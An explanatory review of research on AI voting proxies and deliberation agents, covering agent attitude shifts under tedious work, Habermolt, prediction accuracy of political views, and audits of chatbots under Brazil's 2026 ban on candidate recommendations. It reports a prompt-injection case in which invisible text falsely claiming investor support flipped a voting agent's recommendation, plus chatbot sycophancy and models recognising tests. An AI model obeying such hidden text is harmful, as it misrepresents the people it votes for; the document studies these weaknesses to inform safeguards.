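In Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Hall and his colleagues tested whether an AI agent's stated values change as it works. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, covering every combination of four conditions. In each session, the model played "Worker C" in a team of four and had to summarise a technical document.

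| Condition | Versions |
|---|---|
| Work | Accepted quickly with clear feedback, or rejected for five or six rounds without explanation |
| Pay | Equal, or unequal because of performance, a coin flip or favouritism toward a system run by a human |
| Manager | Respectful or curt |
| Stakes | None mentioned, or a warning that weak performers might be shut down and replaced |

Afterwards the models answered a survey about politics. Only the work condition made much difference to their answers. After repeated rejections, the models were more likely to question the legitimacy of the system, for example by agreeing that society needs radical restructuring. The shift was only about 2% to 5% on a seven-point scale, though for Claude it reached 0.6 standard deviations. A shift can be small on the first measure and large on the second because a model's answers probably vary far less between sessions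 than opinions vary between people. Only Claude also became more favourable to redistribution and labour unions, so the word "Marxist" fits at most one of the three models.

In a smaller follow-up, models wrote notes for a future session, and the notes rarely mentioned politics. But new sessions that read notes from the tedious condition gave more critical answers, even when their own work was easy. This could matter for a political proxy, which would need saved memory to serve the same person for years.

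The experiment does not yet show that a proxy would act against its owner's wishes. The survey asked for the model's own opinions, whereas a proxy would have instructions about the citizen's opinions. A proxy's work, such as reading council agendas, may be dull, but it would not involve a manager who keeps rejecting good work. Some of the models' writing also showed that they recognised the situation as a test. Hall told Gilson that his team still needs to connect the shift in attitudes to behaviour. One way would be to give a proxy a citizen's views and several months of political work, then compare its votes with the citizen's.

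### Recommendations that flip

Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* describes how Hall also tried to fool his own voting agent. He gave Claude Opus 4.5 an account of his views on how companies should be run, then asked it about a shareholder proposal for Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI business. The model recommended voting no, for reasons Hall agreed with. He then added text to the proposal that the model could read but a person could not see, falsely claiming that major investors supported the proposal, and the model changed its recommendation to yes.

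Hall built another agent to imitate ISS, a firm that advises investors on shareholder votes. The agent agreed with ISS on over 90% of 35 real proposals. Most of his attempts to sway it with visible changes to the text failed. However, its advice on a proposal about diversity at Disney changed from no to yes when he added a section claiming that large investors backed such ideas.

In his later essay, Hall writes that small changes in wording can easily flip such recommendations. That overstates the result for the ISS agent, because he reports only one reversal, and it required a whole new section. He also doesn't report how often the advice changed when the text stayed the same. The 90% agreement may also overstate how closely the agent matches ISS. In ECGI's *Can AI Be an Unbiased Proxy Advisor*, an older Meta model agreed with ISS about 74% of the time on more than 5,000 proposals. Hall's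 model was newer, but he may also have adjusted his instructions until they suited his 35 proposals.

Even a rare weakness could matter if many people depend on the same model. A misleading sentence in a ballot measure fools only some voters. Hall imagines a future in which three AI systems cast most shareholder votes. If three systems also ran most citizens' proxies, a sentence that fooled one of them could change millions of votes in the same direction. A campaign could test thousands of wordings on the models before publishing the measure.

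### Who controls the proxy

A company that runs a proxy can change its behaviour at any time. Hall asks what would happen if a citizen told her proxy to file a complaint against the company that built it. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) raises the possibility of a political party paying an AI company to bias its answers. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* makes a similar point about hidden commercial and political interests. These arguments concern incentives, and none documents a company secretly turning a political proxy against its user.

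A new owner could also change a proxy that people already trust. In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) describe how someone could buy the company behind an AI companion and use the companion to manipulate its users.

The eight-week experiment with hidden persuasion is less reassuring about proxies than about ordinary chatbots, because a proxy could bring up politics without waiting for its owner to do so. Its operator could also change how the proxy voted without changing the citizen's mind.

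A proxy would also hold a detailed record of its owner's political views. Lavi replies that people now care less about political anonymity and may not need it once power is widely distributed. But the secret ballot also protects people from employers and relatives, who would still have power over them.

### How delegation could weaken people's views

Schneier and Sanders take seriously an objection that would apply even to a loyal and accurate proxy. People form their political preferences through education, discussion and debate, rather than already having a complete set that an AI could discover. Someone who leaves politics to a proxy may therefore have fewer opportunities to work out what she thinks.

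Suppose a resident has told her AI proxy that she opposes higher taxes, and it votes against a bond for the school roof. At the town meeting, she would have heard a teacher describe lessons moving into the gym because of leaks, and she might have changed her mind. The proxy correctly predicted her opinion that morning, but it took away her chance to reconsider. A test that compared its vote with her current opinion would count this as a success.

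A citizen's AI proxy might record that she opposes spending on schools. If she reads this in a summary of her politics and accepts it, the proxy's guess becomes her opinion. Schneier and Sanders worry that such feedback could push people toward extreme views or leave them without any real convictions.

The strength of this objection depends on what people would do otherwise. Most residents would not have gone to the meeting. Hall points out that California's official voter guide for November 2024 ran to 128 pages, and says most voters he knows guess or leave blanks near the end of the ballot. Those voters would lose little by delegating those choices. The loss would be greater if people who now read, argue and attend meetings stopped doing so.

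Lazar and Cuéllar support some delegation but think people should keep certain parts of democracy for themselves. Citizens who deal with one another directly may come to take each other's interests into account, and a proxy speaking for an excluded minority would be a poor substitute for including the minority's members. Collective decisions also need procedures simple enough for the losing side to understand, challenge and accept, and opaque AI systems make this difficult. This last objection is strong against a legislature of negotiating proxies but weaker against a proxy that casts one vote its owner can check, because those votes can still be counted in the usual way.

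### What is known about reliance

The closest long-running evidence comes from personal advice. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot with no information about them, one given summaries of their earlier conversations, or one given a profile based on a long questionnaire.

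In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot over time, rated it as more competent and became more willing to take its advice. Personalisation made little difference to most of these changes. In the first session, people were less willing to take advice from the personalised chatbots, perhaps because the personalisation seemed presumptuous.

By the end, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Participants whose chatbot had no personalisation, or had conversation memory, had also become less comfortable asking other people. Those in the questionnaire group had not become less comfortable asking friends or experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot using a questionnaire feels more like a machine, making it less likely to replace a human adviser. If so, a proxy that works from a list of stated positions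 might cause less dependence than one that draws on years of conversation.

The researchers also tested over-reliance directly by asking participants to list uses for a household object and letting them accept the AI's suggestions, some of which were impossible. Personalisation did not make people accept more of the impossible ones. But every group used a chatbot, so the study can't show how much chatbot use itself increased over-reliance or how much of the change over the five days came from it.

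*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which people researched issues of concern to British voters. Those who used a chatbot learned as much as those who used a search engine. This makes it less likely that chatbots leave people ignorant in the short term, but it does not show whether people who use them for years remain willing and able to find things out without them.

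None of these studies followed people who used a political proxy for months, so there is no direct evidence on political reliance. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a plan for a six-month experiment, notes that even the effects of ordinary chatbot use on political attitudes have not been adequately tested over the long term under realistic conditions.

### Flattery and political certainty

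A proxy might also strengthen its owner's opinions by agreeing with them. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research overview, cites evidence that flattering chatbots validate users' opinions almost 50% more than other people do, and that users trust and prefer these chatbots. A company that wants people to keep using its proxy therefore has a reason to make it agreeable.

However, a chatbot that tends to agree with people does not necessarily make them more extreme. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave about 1,500 Americans a series of decisions and asked which way they were leaning. For each decision, participants then talked to an ordinary chatbot, a more flattering one, or neither before choosing. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22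 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chat. The more flattering chatbot weakened this effect but did not leave people further apart than they were without a chat.

Most of the 249 experts surveyed had predicted the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery, discount it and still learn from the facts they hear. This is plausible for the conversations in the experiment, which lasted at most four minutes. Only one of the 30 tasks asked people about their support for a government policy, an invented one that would raise incomes but also cause inflation. The others included dividing money with a stranger and forecasting share prices. People may discount flattery less when it concerns a political identity they care about.

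*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment with 1,968 people. Researchers instructed GPT-4 to either strengthen or weaken participants' views on issues such as housing and immigration, while a comparison group had a non-political conversation. The political conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs, with effects lasting up to 21 days, and the experiment found no evidence that the AI could strengthen attitudes. This counts against the fear that chatbots easily make everyone more certain.

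A drop in confidence doesn't show whether the AI helped. People may be thinking more carefully after hearing a good counterargument, or they may trust their own judgement less and be readier to let a proxy decide. The study's measure of confidence cannot distinguish the two. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) had 336 participants, and some with extreme views appeared to become more entrenched when a chatbot disagreed with them. That finding comes from reading the conversations and needs a larger test.

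### Loyalty, ownership and asking first

Lawyers and trustees owe their clients a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to put their own interests first. *Rise of the KnowMeBots* (2025) proposes similar duties for providers of personal AI agents, because the agents could otherwise become "double agents". Hall also wants something close to this duty, along with technical means of checking that a proxy follows its user's instructions. Such checks matter because users can't sue over a breach they don't notice.

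*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) goes further and proposes putting agents under users' control. This would require public access to computing power and to capable models that the big platforms do not own, as well as common standards that let agents work with different services. Platforms can obstruct such agents. Lawfare reports that Amazon blocks ChatGPT and other AI tools, and that Salesforce changed its terms to stop other companies' AI search tools from using data from Slack, its workplace messaging service. User control would reduce the risk that the company behind an agent acts against the user's interests, but a model that a citizen owns could still misinterpret misleading ballot language.

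To address that problem, Hall suggests warning users when small changes in a proposal's wording alter the recommendation. He would also train proxies to judge what a proposal does and to give little weight to claims about who supports it. For now, he thinks people should treat AI as one adviser among several and test voting agents where mistakes would do little harm. He does not intend to let his own agent vote unsupervised.

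Schneier and Sanders would have the proxy ask its owner when it is unsure of her position, and let her choose how often it checks. This helps only if the proxy can tell when it is unsure. It could also ask about a random sample of the questions on which it is confident, and record her answers before revealing its guesses. Suppose it is confident about 200 ballot questions and checks 20 this way. If it gets three wrong, she can expect about 27 mistakes among the other 180, although the sample is so small that the true number could be much lower or higher.

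Random checks would measure the proxy's accuracy but would do little to help its owner form an opinion. Lazar and Cuéllar suggest that some agents could help people work out what their goals should be, as well as pursue goals they already have. Before asking its owner how she wants to vote on the school-roof bond, such a proxy might present the strongest case on each side and tell her when the town meeting is. It would save her less time than a proxy that voted without asking, and saving time is the main reason to have one.

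## Habermolt, a platform where AI proxies deliberate

Joseph Low and Oscar Duys, two software engineers, launched Habermolt, a website where AI proxies discuss public questions without their users present. Each user has a proxy that learns her views, and she can correct whatever it writes in her name. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes how the site works and what went wrong. By the time of the report in May, the site held 140 deliberations, 159 proxies and 2,404 opinions.

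### What a proxy does for its user

Suppose a mother of two signs up. Her proxy asks her one question at a time and saves what seems important in a memory, a text document it consults in every later deliberation.

The choice of questions can already influence her. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, an account by Low and Duys, gives the example of a ban on social media for children under 15. A parent will lean toward a ban if she is asked how worried she is about children's mental health online, but against it if she is asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. This isn't manipulation by most definitions if nobody intends the effect, but she is no more likely to notice it than if someone did.

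She then sets a schedule. At each scheduled time, the proxy looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges that it knows her well enough. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences. Its instructions are to make a clear claim in the first sentence, use no hedges such as "however", and admit when its memory of her gives no clear signal. It can read everyone else's opinions and may propose a statement the whole group could accept. Finally, it ranks all the proposed statements. She may not know any of this has happened. If she prefers, she can choose a deliberation herself, and the proxy will interview her on that topic before it writes.

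Once a week she receives an email about one of her proxy's recent actions. Another language model picks the action most likely to misrepresent her. She can edit the action, ask for a rewrite or withdraw it. But this model compares the proxy's actions with its memory of her, so it will miss any mistake in that memory.

### How a statement wins

Habermolt picks the winning statement with the Schulze method, a way of counting ranked votes that *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) describes. Suppose nine proxies rank three statements: ban social media for under-15s ("Ban"), require a parent's consent ("Consent"), and keep phones out of schools ("Phones").

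| Proxies | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Ban | Consent | Phones |
| 3 | Consent | Phones | Ban |
| 2 | Phones | Ban | Consent |

Ban beats Consent by 6 to 3, Consent beats Phones by 7 to 2, and Phones beats Ban by 5 to 4. Every statement loses to one of the others, so counting head-to-head wins doesn't produce a winner.

The Schulze method also uses chains of wins, each as strong as its weakest win. The chain from Ban to Phones runs through Consent, with wins of 6 and 7 votes, so its strength is 6. Phones beats Ban directly with strength 5, so Ban ranks above Phones. Ban also beats Consent directly with strength 6, while the chain from Consent back to Ban through Phones has strength 5, so Ban ranks above both and wins. When one statement beats every other head to head, the method always selects it.

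Low and Duys concede that someone could skew the outcome by sending in several proxies. In this example, one user could do it by adding two proxies that rank Consent first, Phones second and Ban third. The chain from Consent to Ban would rise to strength 7, and Consent would win. A platform with real power would have to check that each person has only one proxy.

Statements proposed late may also be at a disadvantage. Habermolt places each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking until the proxies rank it themselves. Low and colleagues found exactly one ranking per proxy in each deliberation, which suggests that few proxies, if any, revised their rankings.

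### Proxies that sound alike

The main finding is about homogenisation. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were and compared the results by how the proxies had produced those opinions.

| How the proxy produced the opinion | Mean similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, on Habermolt | 0.745 | 766 |
| On an outside system | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

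The measure is cosine similarity. A language model converts each text into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow, and texts with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, if each text had only two numbers, the arrows (4, 3) and (3, 4) would each be 5 units long, and their similarity would be (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. Opinions on the same question usually score well above 0 even when they disagree, because they share a subject. Only the differences between the rows are therefore informative, and a score of 0.745 doesn't mean the opinions are three-quarters the same.

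In the most extreme deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the words "Technical safety governance is". All but one or so of the proxies had a "substantial" memory of their user, but Low and colleagues set the threshold for that at 200 characters, about two sentences. The instruction to open with a clear claim may also have led the proxies to write similar first sentences.

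Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own default view of a topic replaces what the proxy knows about its user. The result for outside systems supports this explanation if, as Low and colleagues presume, those proxies ran on a wider range of models. *More Is Not More* (2026) cites research finding that training on human preferences narrows the range of a model's answers and that the loss compounds across providers. Browser summaries showed a similar narrowing when they moved partisan news toward neutral wording.

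The comparison with interviews is weaker evidence. There were only 33 opinions, on an unknown mix of topics, and the users had chosen both to be interviewed and what to discuss. People who ask for an interview probably have stronger and more unusual views. Low and colleagues argue that differences between users can't explain the whole gap, but the study's design doesn't rule this out.

The users may also agree with one another more than the public does. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Habermolt* describes a site that deliberately looks like a joke, covered in lobsters. The site probably attracts people who already follow AI, and they may well share some views on technical safety. In that case, it would be accurate for their proxies to express similar opinions. Diversity doesn't prove accuracy, since proxies that wrote at random would produce very diverse opinions that represented nobody.

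A better test would have each proxy write an opinion from memory, then interview the same user on the same topic and write another. The user could then pick the opinion closer to her view without knowing how each was produced.

### Agreeable statements and useful ones

A winning statement should reflect what participants think and be specific enough to act on. In the school roof example, nearly everyone could accept "the town should look after its school buildings", but the council would learn nothing from it. "The district should pay for half the roof from its reserves by September" is useful, but some residents would reject it.

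Low and colleagues compared ten methods of producing a statement across ten deliberations. Two AI judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, read each user's profile and opinion and decided whether a statement represented that user better than a plain summary written by one model. They also scored how ready each statement was for use, from 1 (a bare principle) to 5 (a drafted policy). These are three of the ten methods.

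| Method | More representative than the plain summary: GPT | Claude | Readiness for use: GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summary by one model | 50% | 50% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Summary by one model told to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Habermolt's vote | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |

Both judges rated Habermolt's winning statements the most representative, but the statements were vague, even though the proxies had been instructed to give low ranks to vague statements. Low and colleagues conclude that being representative conflicts with being specific, and that participants' proxies do not recognise the specific summary as their own. Only the GPT judge's ratings support the second conclusion. Claude rated the specific summary nearly as representative as Habermolt's winner and far more useful. Some trade-off is plausible, because each added detail gives someone a reason to object,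 but its size depends on which model is judging. Asking the users would help settle it.

Low and colleagues suggest having a model rewrite the winner to make it more specific. The rewrite would contain commitments that nobody had ranked, so it would need another vote.

### Few users correct their proxies

Eight of the 91 users whose proxies had submitted an opinion on Habermolt later revised one. The others may have been satisfied with what their proxies submitted, or they may never have looked at it. Low and Duys think people would check more often if the outcomes mattered to them. That is likely, but many local decisions matter a great deal and still attract little attention. Schneier and Sanders propose that a proxy ask its owner when it is unsure, but that wouldn't help much if the owner doesn't reply.

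Few corrections are on record. In 12 cases, users explained to the proxy what was wrong. Some said the proxy had overstated their views, and in one of these cases it changed its description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. The rule against hedging probably caused some of these errors. Other users asked for a second consideration or simpler language. One objected that Soviet central planning had failed. The proxy conceded this in its rewrite but still argued for world government, and the user gave up.

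When a user corrects her proxy, the correction can update its memory, which improves its later opinions, but similar mistakes in past deliberations remain until she finds them. She therefore has more to check as the proxy takes part in more deliberations. Habermolt also doesn't record whether a user is correcting an error or has changed her mind.

Low and Duys warn that a proxy nobody corrects stops representing its user and instead reflects the company that built its model. This warning is reasonable for topics that the proxy's memory hardly covers. It is overstated for a user who gave a detailed interview, because the memory still contains her own words.

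### The Habermas Machine keeps people present

Habermolt borrows much of its method from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The Habermas Machine mediates between people who take part themselves. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), a study with 5,734 participants, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased.

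*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* explains the procedure. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system combines these predicted rankings, for example by the Schulze method, to choose which drafts to show. The participants rank those drafts themselves and criticise the winner. The system revises the winning statement, and the participants vote again. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

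Both systems predict what people would prefer. A person using the Habermas Machine can vote against a bad prediction a few minutes later, but on Habermolt the prediction counts as her vote unless she returns to change it.

Groups that used the Habermas Machine were also less divided afterwards. A Habermolt user, by contrast, doesn't take part in the discussion because an AI proxy takes her place, though the winning statement might still make her reconsider. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. That is an objection to the Habermas Machine, whose participants never talk to one another directly, and a stronger objection to Habermolt.

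The Habermas Machine produced informative statements in small groups, but its developers warn that the statements could become bland in large ones. The developers propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table and combining the results in stages. Residents could inspect the statement at every stage and see where their objection disappeared. This arrangement might also help Habermolt's large deliberations.

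### What makes a proxy faithful

Similarity scores can't show whether a proxy is faithful, and judging that first requires a definition of faithfulness. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) propose in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* that a proxy is faithful if it leads to outcomes as good for the participants as those the person herself would have brought about. Requiring the proxy to copy her is too strict a test, because much of what she says makes no difference to the decision. It can also be too weak a test, because small errors in an imperfect copy may grow over several rounds of discussion.

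Suppose the result of a meeting is worth an average of 70 out of 100 to a resident when she attends and 66 when her proxy attends instead, a gap of 4 points. Jarrett and colleagues would calculate this gap for every participant under a range of decision procedures and judge the proxy by the largest gap.

The researchers tested the idea on 1,662 recorded discussions in the style of the Habermas Machine, involving 2,290 people. They trained models to write the participants' critiques of a draft and gave these to the mediator in place of the real ones. With the trained models, predicted agreement with the final statement fell little or not at all, even when the models replaced everyone in the group. But a model estimated that agreement, and the researchers acknowledge that real people would have to confirm it.

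In one example, a participant accepted a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The smaller trained model wrote only that it agreed and that the draft captured the nuances, while the larger one kept the warning. Jarrett and colleagues observed that the mediator tended to ignore unusual critiques, so swapping one person's critique made little difference to the final statement. A proxy judged by outcomes could therefore drop a dissenter's objection and still look faithful, because the objection would have had little effect anyway. Using the worst result from many procedures guards against this, but the experiment tested only one.

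To test Habermolt by this definition, researchers would have to ask users to rank the statements themselves and check whether the same one won. Jarrett and colleagues intend their models for simulations and do not advocate using them to replace people in real decisions.

### How well models predict a person's politics

A proxy that acts alone has to guess its owner's view on questions she has never discussed. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, reports a test from his work with César Hidalgo in which 267 Brazilians chose online between pairs of policies from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, the main presidential candidates in 2022. The researchers trained models on half the participants and used them to predict the choices of the rest from details such as age, education and political orientation.

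The best model was right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models mostly did better than a rule that followed the candidate on the person's side. When both policies came from the same candidate, so the rule gave no answer, the models were right 65% to 77% of the time. They were less accurate for conservatives and for people without a college education. The models are now old, but an error rate of nearly one in four would be high for a proxy voting on hundreds of questions.

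Presidential votes are easier to predict. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model predict how Americans had voted in 2012, 2016 and 2020. Both models were right about 85% of the time, but their predictions of a demographic group's vote share could be off by 10 percentage points or more.

The two results are compatible because most of the errors can favour the same party. In a group of 100 voters, 85% accuracy means 15 mistakes. If 8 favour the Democrats and 7 the Republicans, the group's total is off by one vote. If 13 favour the Democrats and 2 the Republicans, it is off by 11. Asking a model several times doesn't help, because it repeats the same mistake. Qi and colleagues also found that an instruction to be fair could double the error for a group.

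Models also tend to exaggerate the role of party. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) found that party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers among simulated people as among real people. A proxy that exaggerated party in this way would represent a loyal party member well but misrepresent someone like Adam Johnson, the West Virginia voter who usually chooses Republicans and leans left on immigration.

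More information about a person should help a model predict their answers, but the evidence is mixed. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave models people's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the models' predictions with the same people's answers in 19 new studies, some of them political. Average accuracy was 0.748 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random answers score 0.629. Models given only demographic details, including party and ideology, scored 0.746. The full answers did help the models tell people apart, raising the correlation between real and predicted answers from 0.145 to 0.197, which is still low.

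Long interviews have produced better results. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes research that scored models relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. If someone repeats 80% of her survey answers two weeks later and a model matches 66% of her answers, the model scores 66 ÷ 80, or about 0.83. On a general social survey, models built from interviews scored 0.83, while models built from demographics alone scored 0.74. Peng and colleagues say the interviews lasted two hours and caution that some of the interview content may have overlapped with the survey.

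On Habermolt, opinions from proxies with longer memories were slightly more similar to the other opinions (a correlation of 0.15). Perhaps casual chats add little that is relevant to the next question, which would be a reason to interview people on the topic itself.

### Proxies, direct discussion and a single AI

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked people what they thought of being represented this way. Each of 746 Americans tried three ways of helping to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities, on different topics and in random order. In the direct discussion, the participant argued with four AI agents playing other citizens. In the proxy version, an AI interviewed the participant and then argued on their behalf. In the third, a single AI interviewed the participant and wrote the policy alone.

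Participants rated their satisfaction with direct discussion at 7.6 out of 10, with proxies at 6.9 and with the single AI at 6.1. Anthis and colleagues emphasise that proxies closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the fairness gap. The 68% comes from one of three satisfaction measures, and dividing the published effects gives lower figures for the other two.

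| Measure | Proxies' lead over single AI (SD) | Direct discussion's lead over single AI (SD) | Share of gap closed by proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Direct comparison of the three | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

People preferred speaking for themselves even though most thought their proxy had represented them accurately, and accuracy explained almost none of the difference in satisfaction. Some said they felt no agency, or that their proxy had not stood up to others. Everyone else in the direct discussion was an AI, so the experiment can't show how proxies compare with a meeting of real citizens. Asked to imagine that comparison, participants split evenly.

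Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 deliberations among AI agents representing invented people. A proxy moved the budget closer to its owner's wishes if the owner told it to write longer messages, cooperate less or state the owner's preferences in numbers. Proxies also did better when they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than any of the other four models. People who know these tactics, or can pay for a better model, would gain influence for reasons unrelated to the merits of their case. Limiting how much each proxy may say would remove one of these advantages.

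In another 1,000 simulated deliberations, the agents drafted a policy instead of a budget. Every one ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed, so the researchers switched to budgets to force some disagreement. Habermolt's bland winners may have a similar cause, since proxies can agree on general wording while their owners still disagree about how to spend money.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that such statements should work like a compass, suggesting directions for public debate without binding anyone. A council could use a Habermolt result this way by putting the winning statement and the strongest objection to it on the agenda of a meeting open to residents.

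## Brazil's ban on chatbot voting recommendations, and the neutrality tests used elsewhere

Since March 2026, Brazil's electoral rules have forbidden AI services to rank or recommend candidates, even when the user asks. A company that sold Brazilians an AI proxy to help them choose a president would break the rules if the proxy ranked the candidates. OpenAI and Anthropic let their chatbots discuss politics, but they test the answers for slant by checking whether they treat opposing sides alike. Both approaches rule out a chatbot telling people whom to vote for, but they differ on how much other help it may give.

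### What the court forbade

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) runs the country's elections, settles disputes over them and issues resolutions that fill in the details of election law. Its *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), approved unanimously on 2 March, changed the campaign rules for October's general election. One new paragraph forbids providers of AI systems to rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates, campaigns or parties. They also may not give opinions, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone politically, directly or indirectly. According to Richter (2026), in *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*, the aim is to keep algorithms from interfering in voters' free choice.

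The ban applies to the company, so a voter may still ask for a recommendation and a friend may still give one. Michelotti and Dourado (2026), in *Brazil Is Preparing for Its First Real AI Election*, object that the court left "chatbots" undefined and that the rules miss AI companions and small foreign firms. But the wording seems broad enough to cover a companion app, since it applies to any online service that offers an AI system. The meaning of "ranking" is much less clear, because any correct answer to a voter who asks who is leading in the polls puts the candidates in order.

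The resolution sets no penalty for breaking the ban. Fernando Neisser, an election lawyer, explains in Courthouse News' *Brazil court bans AI chatbots from offering election advice* that a resolution can spell out how a law applies but can't create a new offence or punishment. The court could order a company to comply and fine it for each day it didn't, but would have to set the amount case by case, and the company could appeal. Neisser also points out that the court had had working agreements with social media platforms for years but had none yet with OpenAI.

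On 27 July, ten weeks before the vote, the TSE (2026) issued an ordinance on enforcement. Companies with more than five million monthly users in Brazil had until 16 August to file a compliance plan. In its plan, a chatbot company had to describe its safeguards against recommending candidates, how it would stop users from getting round them, and how often it would test them before and during the election. The court could order an audit and would not accept a company's word as proof.

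The consequences of not filing were mild. The court would name the company on its website, demand the missing information directly and keep the company off the registers for services that sell political promotion. That last measure could hurt a social network, but not a chatbot company that sells no political advertising. Smaller companies had to obey the ban but had to explain how only if the court asked.

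### How often chatbots ranked the candidates

A few weeks after the ban took effect, the news agency AFP asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini for the best candidates, and all three ranked them. According to AFP's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026), ChatGPT favoured Romeu Zema and Tarcísio de Freitas, although Freitas had ruled out running. President Lula ranked between second and fifth. His main rival, Flávio Bolsonaro, a son of former president Jair Bolsonaro, ranked last or did not appear. Google replied that Gemini responds to users' prompts and does not necessarily reflect the company's views. That is no defence under the ban, which applies "even on request".

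The fullest evidence comes from *Boca de IA* (2026), a series of audits by the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio). For the May round, researchers opened a new free account on each of seven services and put 12 questions to each, starting a new conversation for every question so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. They asked who the candidates were, whom to vote for, who would be best on crime, health and the economy, and who would make the best governor in each of five states. They also asked whether Brazil's voting machines are reliable.

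*IAs violam regra eleitoral em 90% das respostas analisadas* (Alves, 2026) reports the results of the July round, which covered the governors' races in all 27 states and districts. Because no settled case law existed, the researchers treated any ranking as a breach, whatever it was based on. They also counted answers that declined to choose but then listed candidates by their standing in the polls, as one of Claude's did.

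| Service | March | May | July, president | July, governors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% | 67% | 100% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% | 67% | 85% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% | 50% | 81% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% | 100% | 81% |
| Average | 66% | 78% | 81% | 93% |

*Share of answers that ranked candidates. The March and May figures combine both kinds of race.*

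Meta AI accounts for the whole rise to 78% between the March round, which preceded the ban, and May. It had blocked election questions in March and switched to a new family of models in April. Without Meta AI, the average fell slightly, from 77% to 74%, so the overall rise doesn't show that the ban backfired.

July's overall figure of 90% also can't be compared directly with May's. The percentages imply that about four-fifths of the July questions were about candidates for governor, against fewer than half in May, and chatbots ranked those candidates more often. The May percentages also appear to rest on only 11 answers per service, so one answer changes a score by nine points. DeepSeek had the lowest rate in May but ranked presidential candidates every time in July. One round of tests is therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot will behave on polling day, and all the rounds took place before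 the deadline for compliance plans.

Some breaches were much worse than others. When asked who would be best on crime, Grok advised the user to regard Ronaldo Caiado as having the best record of reducing violence in a state, which is close to telling someone how to vote. When asked about the best governor for São Paulo, Perplexity called Freitas the strongest name, partly because a betting market gave him an 82.5% chance of winning, an answer that confuses popularity with ability to do the job. Other breaches were lists of candidates in poll order, which newspapers print every week. Counting all of these as equal violations makes the ban look more widely flouted than a narrower reading would.

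The audits also found answers that complied with the ban and were still somewhat useful. When asked about the race for governor of Pernambuco, DeepSeek did not name anyone and suggested comparing the candidates' proposals, records, alliances and priorities.

### The last weeks before the vote

Chatbots went further when they were given details about the voter. In late June, the campaign group Ekō invented three Brazilian voters with different politics and asked four chatbots the same 25 questions for each one. In most cases the chatbots recommended a candidate who matched the voter's profile, according to Diário da Região's *Alucinação eleitoral* (2026). Grok told the conservative that voting for Lula made no sense for someone with those views, and suggested Lula to the progressive. ITS Rio's test could not have detected this because its questions included no details about the voter.

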